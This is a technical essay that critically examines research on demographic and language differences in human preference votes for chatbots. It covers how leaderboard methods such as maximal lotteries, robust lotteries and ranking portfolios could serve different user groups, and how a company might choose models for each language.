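The rank shifts are published without margins of error. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. With 2,200 comparisons and 28 models, each model appears about 157 times, so its win rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the models' true average win rates were spread evenly from 30% to 70%, neighbours in the ranking would be about 1.5 points apart. Sampling error would then move a typical model by about two places in a ranking fitted to one stratum alone, even if all 22 strata had identical preferences. That is more than the published shifts for ethnicity and politics, and slightly less than the shift for age.

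The published rankings should be less noisy than that, because the hierarchical model pulls each group towards the average. The strata are of similar size, so there is no obvious reason for noise to produce larger differences by age than by politics. Age therefore probably matters more than the other two attributes. The figure of 2.8 is less certain, because the model pulls groups together less when an attribute appears to matter, which leaves more noise in the age rankings as well as more of the real difference.

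Tie rates give a cleaner comparison. Participants aged 18–34 called a tie in 9.7% of comparisons, and those aged 55 and over did so in 12.5%. With roughly 4,400 comparisons in each age group, the gap is about four standard errors. Older participants seem to vote differently, but their higher tie rate doesn't show that they prefer different models.

Magistral is a riskier example. Petrova and colleagues chose it from 28 models because its shift was large, and it belongs to a group of models with overlapping scores, where a small change can move a model several places. Its fall with age in both countries is harder to attribute to chance, although the two results may not be independent because a single statistical model produced both.

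HUMAINE's data are public, so shuffling the age labels among participants, refitting the model and measuring the average shift would settle the question. Even if the real shift is larger than those from shuffled labels, it might come from what people ask about, because participants chose their own topics. That would matter for a claim about older people's tastes, but it wouldn't change the conclusion about the proxy, since a language label doesn't capture the shift whatever its cause.

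Knowing one attribute may not be enough either. Petrova and colleagues checked whether they could predict tie rates for combined groups, such as older Hispanic Americans, by adding up the separate effects. For age and politics in the US, this left only 7% of the variation between the combined groups unexplained, but for age and ethnicity it left 41%. The highest figure, 50% for politics and ethnicity in the UK, is doubtful because some of those groups are tiny. For example, Black supporters of Reform UK supplied only 26 comparisons, so their tie rate has a standard error of about 6 points.

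### Rankings for individual voters

Within a language, preferences could differ between individuals as well as between demographic groups. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied an early Chatbot Arena collection that, unlike the 2025 release, identifies each voter. Of its 13,383 users, they kept the 115 who had cast at least 25 votes, and considered only English prompts. They ranked the models for each user and correlated each ranking with the pooled one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

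They did this with two scoring methods, the Bradley-Terry model and Elo. Elo, the chess rating system, starts every model at the same rating and moves points from the loser to the winner after each vote.

| | Bradley-Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the pooled ranking | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.55 and 0.75 | −0.32 and 0.90 |
| Users with a correlation below 0.5 | 94% | 70% |

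Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading for model selection". But with few votes per person, correlations could be low even if people's tastes did not differ.

Suppose all 115 users had identical preferences, and the 20 models' true average win rates ran evenly from 25% to 75%. The users wrote 59 different prompts on average, so each model would appear about six times in a typical user's votes. Its win rate for that user would have a standard error of about 20 points, which is larger than the true differences between most models. A ranking based on these win rates would have a correlation of only about 0.55 with the true order, or about 0.4 for a user with 25 votes. The Elo result of 0.43 is therefore close to what identical users would produce.

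The Bradley-Terry result is stranger, because the same votes give an average of 0.04 by this method and 0.43 by Elo, and it is hard to see how real tastes could produce that difference. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it is certainly more sensitive to small numbers of votes. If a user cast 25 votes at random, about ten of the 20 models would lack either a win or a loss, and Bradley-Terry can't give such a model a finite score. Elo moves a model by only 16 points after a first win. Yet infinite scores don't obviously explain an average so close to zero, since a model that wins all its votes is usually a good one. Something else in the fitting may be responsible.

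There is some evidence of real differences between the users. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a network to predict a person's scores for the models from the topics and style of their prompts. Its error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry than the error from predicting the average scores for everyone. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the network's design by its performance on those same users, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new users.

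A better test would split each person's votes into two random halves and rank the models from each half. If individual tastes affect the rankings, a person's two rankings should agree more with each other than with rankings from equally large samples of other people's votes. Having few votes per person would lower both kinds of agreement, so its effect couldn't be mistaken for a difference in taste.

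Prompt language would reveal none of the differences, however large they turn out to be, because all 115 users would be in the English group.

### The same answers in five countries

HUMAINE and the Chatbot Arena study describe preferences within a single language. Comparing languages requires voters with known demographics in each language, preferably judging the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports such a survey, run as part of the Community Alignment project. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with each sample representative of its country in age, gender, education and region.

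Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose the best of four short answers to each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four answers. One was its default, and the researchers selected the other three so that two leaned towards opposite values and one was balanced. Professional translators translated the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, so people in different countries judged the same answers, apart from any changes introduced by translation.

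Most of the questions used two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each answer scored 0 if it was at one end of a scale, 1 if it was at the other end and 0.5 if it was balanced. Each person's score was the average for the answers they chose.

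People within each country differed widely, but the five countries' distributions looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two scales explain a lot of the variation within countries but not the variation between them, at least for everyday prompts.

This is surprising, since the scales come from research on how countries differ. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify a person's country from their answers to a large international survey of values. For 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, it was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So people in different countries may disagree about God and the family and still want similar help writing a wedding toast. An analyst shouldn't assume that two language groups prefer different chatbots just because their cultures differ.

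The two results are less contradictory than they look. Agarwal and colleagues gave their classifier all of a person's answers at once, while Zhang and colleagues reduced each person's choices to an average on each scale. A classifier that used all 20 choices might be able to identify countries too. (The votes in *PLURAL* itself can't settle this, because language models generated them from the survey answers.)

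Countries also differed widely in how often people chose Llama's default answer, which the averages don't show. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues exclude these choices from their main analysis because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values and would have skewed the scores. With tens of thousands of choices per country, chance can't explain the 26-point gap between Americans and Indians. The two groups may want different kinds of answer, or translation may have made the default worse by more than it did the alternatives.

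Grouping by language would hide this gap. Half of the Indian participants read the survey in English and half in Hindi, so an English group would contain 3,000 Americans and about 1,500 Indians. If the Indians who read English chose the default 35% of the time, like Indians as a whole, the rate for the English group would be

$$\frac{3000 \times 0.61 + 1500 \times 0.35}{4500} \approx 0.52$$

which is almost the same as the rates for French and Italian. An analyst would conclude that people who read English, French and Italian like the default equally, and would miss the disagreement between Americans and Indians.

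Comparing the Indian participants who used English with those who used Hindi could also help show whether language matters when country is held constant, but Zhang and colleagues report them as a single group. The comparison would not be decisive, because participants chose their own language. Those who chose English may have had more education, or may have come from southern states where Hindi is less common.

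#### How the models' values change with language

Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same two scales. Its labels matched the researchers' own 80–91% of the time. In English, almost every model's answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The same was mostly true in French, Italian and Portuguese, but in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B stressed inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi.

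An Indian voter's choices could therefore differ between English and Hindi even if the voter's own values stayed the same.

The models were also similar to each other in English, and the range of their answers included only 41% of the survey participants' scores. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt in the ordinary way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. If neither answer in a comparison expresses the values a voter prefers, the vote can't reveal that preference. Demographic labels on the LMArena votes wouldn't solve this, and a small gap between language groups doesn't prove that the groups want the same things.

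The share of four-answer sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60% when the model was told to write answers with diverse values. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build a public dataset of votes, also called Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. The annotators gave their age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation.

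### Hiding the labels

An analyst could use this collection to test prompt language as a proxy by hiding the annotators' demographics. The analyst could examine whether an annotator picks the default answer, which was one of the four options in the first turn of every conversation, but not which model people prefer, because all the answers come from Llama.

1. Select prompts that annotators in all five countries saw in translation, so that the tasks are the same in every language.
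2. Divide the annotators at random into two halves. Use the first half to calculate what share of the votes in each language comes from each age group, gender and education level. This takes the place of an outside survey.
3. Hide the demographic labels of the second half. Run a language detector on their prompts and calculate how often people chose the default in each language.
4. Combine the two sets of figures into a weighted estimate, a regression estimate and an assumption-free range for the gap between each pair of demographic groups.
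5. Reveal the labels and calculate the true gaps. Resample whole annotators to find the margin of error, because half of them made 67 or more comparisons each.
6. Repeat with other random halves and other outcomes, such as whether people chose the longest answer. Record how often each estimate had the right sign, how far it was from the truth, and how wide the range was.

An analyst should compare the proxy's errors with the errors from always guessing that there is no gap. Many of the true gaps will be small, so that guess may be more accurate than the proxy. If the proxy isn't more accurate, it shouldn't be used to estimate disparities.

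Zhang and colleagues' published figures show how badly the regression estimate could fail. The table lists the age of their annotators beside the survey results for the default answer.

| Country | Annotators aged 18–34 | Survey choices for the default answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | 61% |
| France | 45% | 51% |
| Italy | 48% | 53% |
| Brazil | 51% | 45% |
| India | 74% | 35% |

If the countries are treated as language groups, a straight line fitted across them implies that people under 35 choose the default 16% of the time and everyone else 85% of the time. A 70-point gap between age groups is not credible. It arises because the line attributes the whole difference between countries to age, and India has both the youngest annotators and the lowest rate for the default. The two columns describe different people, which is a flaw, but an analyst who used an outside table for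 the LMArena votes would have the same problem. Most analysts would reject an estimate of 70 points, but they might well believe an estimate of 10 points that arose in the same way.

Nobody appears to have published a test of prompt language that hides known demographic labels, groups users by the proxy instead, and compares the results. Chen and colleagues ran an equivalent test on mortgage applications, using location as a proxy for race. Khalaf and colleagues analysed both language groups and ethnic groups, but they couldn't check one against the other because the language groups came from LMArena and the ethnic groups from HUMAINE.

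Community Alignment would be a fair test for age, gender, education and politics, but much too easy for country of residence. The company that recruited the annotators required native speakers of English in the US, French in France, Italian in Italy and Portuguese in Brazil, so every country except India has exactly one language. In India, the researchers assigned people to Hindi or English according to which they knew better, whereas only 13% of the Hindi speakers in the *RealityTest* survey, who chose for themselves, used Hindi with AI. All the annotators also had to know some English, and 69% of those in India were men. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people that is better balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

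Testing whether models serve some groups worse than others would require votes comparing several models, from people whose demographics are known and who chose their language freely. HUMAINE could grow into such a collection if its new participants were free to write in any language. It now has nearly 27,000 evaluators and 29 models, according to Prolific's *Product Updates*, and its pool has expanded to the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa, according to Prolific's *HUMAINE* page. LMArena might not need new data to test language as a proxy for country, if it kept approximate locations for the votes it has already released.

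## Choosing models with language groups

A company with users in many languages could give everyone the same model, give each language its own, or divide its traffic among several models. Most recent proposals take the last approach, replacing the pooled ranking with a small set of models and using groups such as languages to choose them.

### Maximal lotteries

A lottery here is a list of models with a probability for each. When a prompt arrives, the system draws one model at random using these probabilities. A *maximal lottery* is one that no model or other lottery beats on average. The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the idea for elections in the 1960s, and Khalaf and colleagues build on recent work that applies it to language models.

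Let $M_{ij}$ be the win margin of model $i$ over model $j$. If one side plays the mixture $p$ and an opponent plays the mixture $q$, the average margin is $p^\top M q$, and the maximal lottery is

$$p^\star = \arg\max_p \min_q \; p^\top M q$$

The opponent knows $p$ and picks whatever does best against it. No mixture can guarantee more than a 50% win rate, because the opponent can copy it and tie. A maximal lottery always guarantees 50% on the votes used to calculate it.

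If one model beats every other, the lottery always picks that model. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent such a cycle. A developer also can't increase its model's total probability in the lottery by entering identical copies.

The trouble starts when the margins come from pooled votes. In Khalaf and colleagues' example of English and Spanish voters, every preference is 80% to 20%, and the groups disagree only about models 1 and 3: English voters prefer model 1, and Spanish voters prefer model 3. If English supplies a share $\alpha$ of the votes, the pooled margin of model 1 over model 3 is

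$$0.6\alpha - 0.6(1-\alpha) = 0.6(2\alpha - 1)$$

This is positive whenever English has more than half the votes. Model 1 then beats both rivals, and the lottery gives it to everyone, including Spanish voters, who prefer it to model 3 in only 20% of comparisons. A drop in the English share from 51% to 49% moves about half the users to a different model, because the pooled preferences then form a cycle and the lottery gives models 1 and 3 just under half the traffic each.

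### Robust lotteries

A *robust lottery* maximises the win rate that a mixture can guarantee when the group weights are uncertain. The analyst starts from the observed weights $w_0$ and chooses a radius $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which is the largest share of the total weight that may move from some groups to others. Writing $M(w)$ for the margins pooled with weights $w$, the robust lottery is

$$\arg\max_p \; \min_{w:\ \frac12\lVert w-w_0\rVert_1\le\rho} \; \min_q \; p^\top M(w)\, q$$

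With $\rho=0$, the method is the ordinary maximal lottery. With $\rho=1$, all the weight can fall on any one group, so the method maximises the worst-group win rate against the strongest opponent in that group.

Suppose English has 70% of the votes in the example and Spanish has 30%. The robust lottery changes with $\rho$ as follows, and it never gives model 3 any probability.

| $\rho$ | English shares allowed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Guaranteed win rate |
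|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 40–100% | 91% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 20–100% | 77% | 23% | 43% |
| 1 | 0–100% | 67% | 33% | 40% |

The 50% in the top row applies to any pool that is at least 60% English, but not to Spanish voters separately, who still get a model that loses to model 3 four times out of five. A guarantee covers each group on its own only if $\rho$ is large enough to put all the weight on any single group. In the LMArena data, where Chinese has 6.9% of the votes, that requires a $\rho$ of at least 0.93.

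With $\rho=1$, the mixture is two thirds model 1 and one third model 2. Spanish voters prefer model 1 to model 3 20% of the time, and model 2 to model 3 80% of the time. The mixture therefore wins ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 80% = 40% of the time against model 3 among Spanish voters. It also wins 40% of the time against model 1 in both languages, and more against every other opponent. No single model can guarantee more than 20%.

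It looks odd from a user's point of view that a third of all prompts go to model 2, since both groups strongly prefer model 1 to it. Model 2 is included because it beats model 3, and the mixture has to hold up against an opponent who offers model 3 to Spanish speakers. If we instead average each model's win rate over its two rivals, all three models score 50% among Spanish voters, so the mixture doesn't raise their average. English voters' average falls from 80% with model 1 to 70% with the mixture. The robust lottery therefore helps only if the worst opponent is the right test. That test is sensible for a company that fears losing Spanish-speaking customers to a competitor, but harder to justify for a public body that just wants people to get answers they like.

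#### How large the radius should be

Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for choosing $\rho$ from the data. For $K$ groups, $n$ votes and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, it is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

With four languages, 37,109 votes and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives a radius of about 0.025. That allows for random error in the language shares if the votes are independent and the site's visitors are the people the analyst cares about. It is far too small to correct for who visits the site. English has 70.5% of the votes in the four groups, but Zahra and colleagues quote estimates of three Chinese-speaking internet users for every four English-speaking ones. At that ratio, English would have at most 57% of the four-language total, a shift of at least 13 points. To protect against that kind of error, an analyst has to choose a larger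 $\rho$ by judgement.

### Results on real votes

Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on held-out LMArena votes, repeating the process on 200 resampled datasets. As $\rho$ increased, win rates rose for the worst-served languages and fell modestly for the best-served ones.

The ordinary maximal lottery put nearly all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a larger $\rho$, the mixture spread to several models, but it is less certain which ones. They were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 in one of the paper's analyses, while o3 and Llama 4 Maverick stand out in the average over the resampled datasets.

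The mixtures also became more reliable. The gap between their win rate on the votes used to calculate the lottery and their win rate on new votes shrank from about 6 percentage points at $\rho=0$ to about 2 at $\rho=1$. This is a real advantage, but spreading the choice over several models could produce it even if the languages didn't differ.

Noise also affects which models the method selects. With an average of ten Chinese votes per pair, even the best model can easily trail a rival by chance, so the method may hedge against a weakness that doesn't exist. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the robust lottery will choose a single model if it is at least as good as every rival in every language and better than each of them in at least one. But their proof applies to the margins given to the method, and margins estimated from ten votes are often wrong.

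The same analysis on HUMAINE covered 15 models and grouped voters by ethnicity. The largest of the four groups had 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. Again, a larger $\rho$ improved the worst group's result on new votes and made the best-served groups' results modestly worse. Because voters stated their ethnicity, these groups support conclusions about people better than prompt language does. But the differences between the ethnic groups' model rankings are small, and sampling error could explain them. Since the improvement still appeared, it is more plausible that much of the benefit comes from spreading probability over several good models. A useful control would be a mixture that is just as spread out but ignores the groups. If it raised the worst-group win rate as much, the language labels would be unnecessary.

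A mixture can also be expensive. At the prices Khalaf and colleagues list, a million input tokens cost \$1.25 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, \$0.24 with Llama 4 Maverick and \$15 with Opus 4. Sending a tenth of all input to Opus 4 would cost more than sending everything to Gemini. The calculation is a linear program, so an analyst can add a limit on average cost. Khalaf and colleagues did this for a range of budgets and found that robust lotteries had a substantially better worst-group win rate than ordinary ones on the same budget.

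### Portfolios of rankings

Moondra and colleagues propose a *portfolio*, a small collection of rankings such that almost every vote fits at least one of them. A ranking *covers* a vote if it gave the losing model at most a probability $\lambda$ of winning. With $\lambda=0.35$, for example, it must have given the winner at least a 65% chance. The simplest way to build a portfolio is to start with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly add the one that covers the most remaining votes until coverage is high enough.

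Of 389 rankings (the pooled one and those for 388 groups), five together cover more than 96% of the votes. The pooled ranking alone covers 21% at the same threshold. The paper concludes that the vast majority of users belong to one of five "preference clusters".

The coverage measure can't support that conclusion, because it counts a vote as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it. Nobody has to say in advance which ranking applies to which voter. Imagine five rankings in random order, with scores so far apart that each predicts every result with near certainty. Each has an even chance of putting the winner of a given vote above the loser, so the chance that all five get it wrong is

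$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3\%$$

Five random rankings would therefore cover about 97% of the votes on average. Two rankings would cover every vote that has a winner if one were the exact reverse of the other.

The comparison with random rankings can also be made at $\lambda=0.5$, where a ranking only has to place the winner no lower than the loser. The better of the paper's two search methods needed four rankings to cover 95% of the votes, while four random rankings would cover about 94%.

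The pooled ranking does badly on this measure because its scores are close together, so it rarely makes a confident prediction. Rankings from tiny groups often have extreme scores, for the same reasons that they are unreliable, so they do well on it. At $\lambda=0.35$, the step-by-step method chose the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian prompts that need specialist knowledge. At $\lambda=0.05$, its choices included the ranking for Latin. Most votes come from English prompts, so these rankings must get most of their coverage there. It seems unlikely that many English-speaking users share the preferences of people who ask about code in Arabic.

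A fairer test would use only the prompt's language and task to assign each vote to a ranking, before looking at the result, and then measure how well the rankings predict new votes. A portfolio that passed would be useful because a company could apply the same rule to new prompts.

#### Portfolios of models

Moondra and colleagues also choose portfolios of models, and report that a portfolio of six covers twice as many votes as the top six models in the pooled ranking. Each vote compares only two models, which is very little evidence about the voter's opinion of 50 others, so they have to guess it. They give more weight to rankings that predicted the vote well, then use the weighted rankings to estimate the probability that a third model would be at least as good as the winner.

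The three sets of coverage figures don't seem to measure coverage the same way either. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 10.6% of votes in the figures for the pooled ranking, but 16.2% in those for one of the portfolios. This difference may account for part of the reported advantage.

A shortlist should still contain models that differ from each other. Three of the top five models in the pooled ranking are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who dislikes one of them will probably dislike the other two, so a list of the top five offers less choice than it appears to. By the paper's figures, adding a second version of Gemini raises coverage by less than a percentage point. An analyst can spot near-duplicates like these without using language groups.

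### Conditioning on language and task together

A single lottery for all Polish prompts chooses models the same way for code and for poems. *NashEval*, the method in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, calculates a separate maximal lottery for each context, which can combine language with several task tags. This helps when language groups differ in their mix of tasks. If Polish speakers favour a model only because they ask for code more often, the method can choose that model for code in every language without changing the choice for other Polish prompts.

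Finer contexts contain fewer votes, and many pairs of models never meet in a given context. NashEval therefore predicts each pair's margin from the context and corrects the prediction using the votes that exist. For a given pair of models and context $x$, the corrected value is

$$\Gamma = \hat\mu(x) + \frac{S}{\hat e(x)}\left(Z - \hat\mu(x)\right)$$

Here $\hat\mu(x)$ is the predicted margin, $S$ is 1 if the site showed this pair and 0 otherwise, and $\hat e(x)$ is the estimated probability that it would show the pair. $Z$ is the vote, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If the site showed the pair, the formula adds the prediction's error, scaled up to compensate for the times the site showed other pairs.

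With this correction, the errors in the two estimates multiply instead of each biasing the result directly. If the predicted margin is wrong by 0.10 and the estimated probability is wrong by a tenth of its value, the remaining bias is about 0.01. NashEval then trains a model that maps a context directly to a mixture, so it doesn't have to solve a new game for every prompt.

The paper applies the method to 17,480 LMArena votes on 15 models. Each context combines a prompt's language with tags for code, mathematics and instruction following. NashEval puts all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro for English prompts with none of the three tags, and all of it on DeepSeek R1 for English coding prompts. For comparison, the paper also calculates a lottery directly from the votes in each context. The two methods agree fully on the untagged English prompts, and the direct lottery gives DeepSeek R1 71.4%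 on the coding prompts. But for English instruction-following prompts without code or mathematics, NashEval divides most of the probability between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the direct lottery gives 58.3% to GPT-4.1.

That disagreement isn't surprising, because some contexts the paper shows have as few as 100 votes, and 15 models make 105 pairs. A context near that minimum has about one vote per pair, so the direct lottery is a poor standard for judging NashEval. The paper treats the comparison as descriptive because nobody knows the true answer.

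The paper also measures how much probability would have to move to turn one group's lottery into another's. This averages 61% between pairs of language groups and is 90% between prompts with and without code. Large figures need not mean large differences in preferences, because lotteries can change abruptly when preferences hardly do, as in the English and Spanish example. Shuffling the labels would show how much the lotteries differ by chance. The result for code is more credible because it compares only two large groups, and it suggests that analysts who condition on language should also condition on task.

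The test with known answers used ten models and 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, a benchmark for systems that choose a model for each prompt. Three external judges, rather than the public, supplied the preferences. An opponent who knew the true margins for each prompt could beat a single maximal lottery 71% of the time and NashEval, which tailors the choice to the prompt, 69% of the time. NashEval also did only slightly better in a direct contest, beating the maximal lottery by about 51.5% to 48.5%.

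### Groups that nobody named

A robust lottery based on language protects, on average, the language groups that the analyst named, but not groups within a language, such as the age groups whose rankings differed in HUMAINE.

A mixture that wins 52% of English votes against some rival could be winning 58% among voters under 55 and only 28% among those aged 55 and over, if the older group casts a fifth of the votes (0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 28% = 52%). Even with a guaranteed win rate of 40% for the whole language, the win rate could in principle be zero in any subgroup that casts up to 60% of the votes.

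Robust optimisation can even leave such people worse off. With $\rho=1$, only the worst-served language affects the objective. The method will shift some of Gemini's share to Llama 4 Maverick if that helps Polish voters, even if older English speakers dislike the change, as long as English as a whole stays above the minimum. An analyst who reported only the worst-group win rate would see an improvement.

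Adding more groups only partly solves the problem. Even where demographic labels exist, each new group adds another contest that the mixture might lose by chance. The guaranteed win rate can only stay the same or fall with each addition. With hundreds of small groups, the worst one would probably be the one whose votes were least representative.

The lottery's guarantee is also an average over random draws. If the system draws a new model for every prompt, everyone faces the same odds. If it draws once per person and keeps the result, some Spanish speakers in the example will always have model 1, which loses 80% of the time to model 3.

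### Protecting groups without naming them

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, propose a method that needs no labels. They want the top $k$ places of a leaderboard to represent any large group of users who agree with each other. They therefore require the list to be *locally stable*, meaning that for every model outside the top $k$, at most a fraction $1/k$ of users prefer it to all $k$ models on the list. A top-five list fails if more than 20% of users prefer the same excluded model to everything on it, whether or not those users share a language, an age or a profession.

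They show why ordinary votes are not enough to check this. Take six models, A to F, and two imaginary populations:

- In one, 60% of people rank the models from A to F, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order.
- In the other, there are ten equally common rankings. Everybody's favourite is A, B or C, and everybody puts F fourth.

In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the time in every pair, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks the models from A to F. Choosing A, B and C suits the second population very well, but 40% of the first would prefer F to any of those three. Replacing C with F would give that 40% a model they prefer.

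A site cannot tell these populations apart using anonymous votes on single pairs, no matter how many it collects. It needs several votes from the same person, and the LMArena release lacks that information.

Haghtalab and colleagues' method asks each user to make a series of comparisons and chooses later pairs in light of earlier answers. It selects some models that satisfy many of the users, sets those users aside, and then looks for models to satisfy the rest. It makes demanding assumptions:

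- Each user has a fixed ranking of the models. Someone who prefers one model for code and another for poetry breaks this assumption, unless the analyst treats the person as two different users.
- Each user makes enough comparisons. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, while Chatbot Arena's users had averaged 2.7 votes each by January 2024.
- The site can choose which pairs each person sees. An analyst with a fixed collection of votes can't.

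The proven guarantee is also weak. For a ranking, the theorem's upper bound on the fraction of dissatisfied users is at least 64 times $1/k$. For a top-ten list, that bound exceeds 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The practical evidence comes from simulations, in which Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models in the LMArena release and simulated users whose preferences varied around the rankings for 20 categories of prompt. The usual Bradley-Terry leaderboard failed the stability test for the top four and top five models when users stayed close to their category's ranking, and for the top five when they varied somewhat more. It passed when they varied a lot, because no large group agreed on an excluded model. Both of the paper's methods passed every time. The simulated users met the assumptions by design, so the results don't show how the methods would perform with real visitors.

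Even a perfectly stable list protects only fairly large groups. Polish voters, with 13% of the votes in Khalaf and colleagues' four languages, would be too small a group for a top-five list to protect, but large enough for a top-ten list. Chinese voters, with 6.9%, would need a top-15 list. The members of a group also have to agree on the same excluded model, so older English speakers would benefit only if there were enough of them and they agreed on one.

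*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) also avoids named groups, by predicting a Bradley-Terry ranking from the text of each prompt. It can pick up language, task and writing style without labels for any of them. But it gives the same ranking to everyone who sends the same prompt, so it can't represent disagreement between them.

### A mixture, a model per language or a single model

A system can detect the language of a prompt before it chooses a model, so it often doesn't need to compromise on one mixture for all language groups. In the English and Spanish example, the best single model guarantees a worst-group win rate of 20%, and the robust mixture guarantees 40%. Giving English speakers model 1 and Spanish speakers an equal mixture of all three models guarantees 50% in both groups, which is the highest possible guarantee.

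A company choosing a model for each language also needs only the service claim, that the model usually gives better answers to requests in that language. This claim is enough as long as the company weights the votes to match the tasks in its own traffic.

The main obstacle is a shortage of votes. In Polish, each pair of models has an average of 19 votes. Suppose the model that ranks first when votes from all languages are pooled would win 55% of Polish votes against a rival in the long run. In a sample of 19 votes, the rival would still come out ahead about a third of the time. With 22 such rivals, at least one would almost certainly look better than the pooled favourite. A company that gave each language its apparent winner would often replace a good model with a worse one.

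A single model is therefore a sensible default, particularly for languages with few votes, and it is cheaper to test and maintain. The company should switch a language to another model only when new votes in that language, ideally analysed with a hierarchical statistical model, show a clear benefit. If one model leads in every well-measured language, using a mixture or choosing separately for each language offers no benefit.

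Mixtures make more sense when the system can't observe the group that matters. A chatbot usually doesn't know a user's age, so it can't give older people a different model. Choosing a model at random from the mixture limits how poorly any one group is served, but the company needs votes labelled by group from another source to calculate the mixture. Letting users switch models themselves may work better, because they know their own preferences and don't have to reveal their age.

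A temporary mixture is also a good way to collect the missing votes. A company unsure which of two models to use for Polish could split its Polish traffic between them and ask some users to compare answers from both. About 780 independent votes would give it an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45%.
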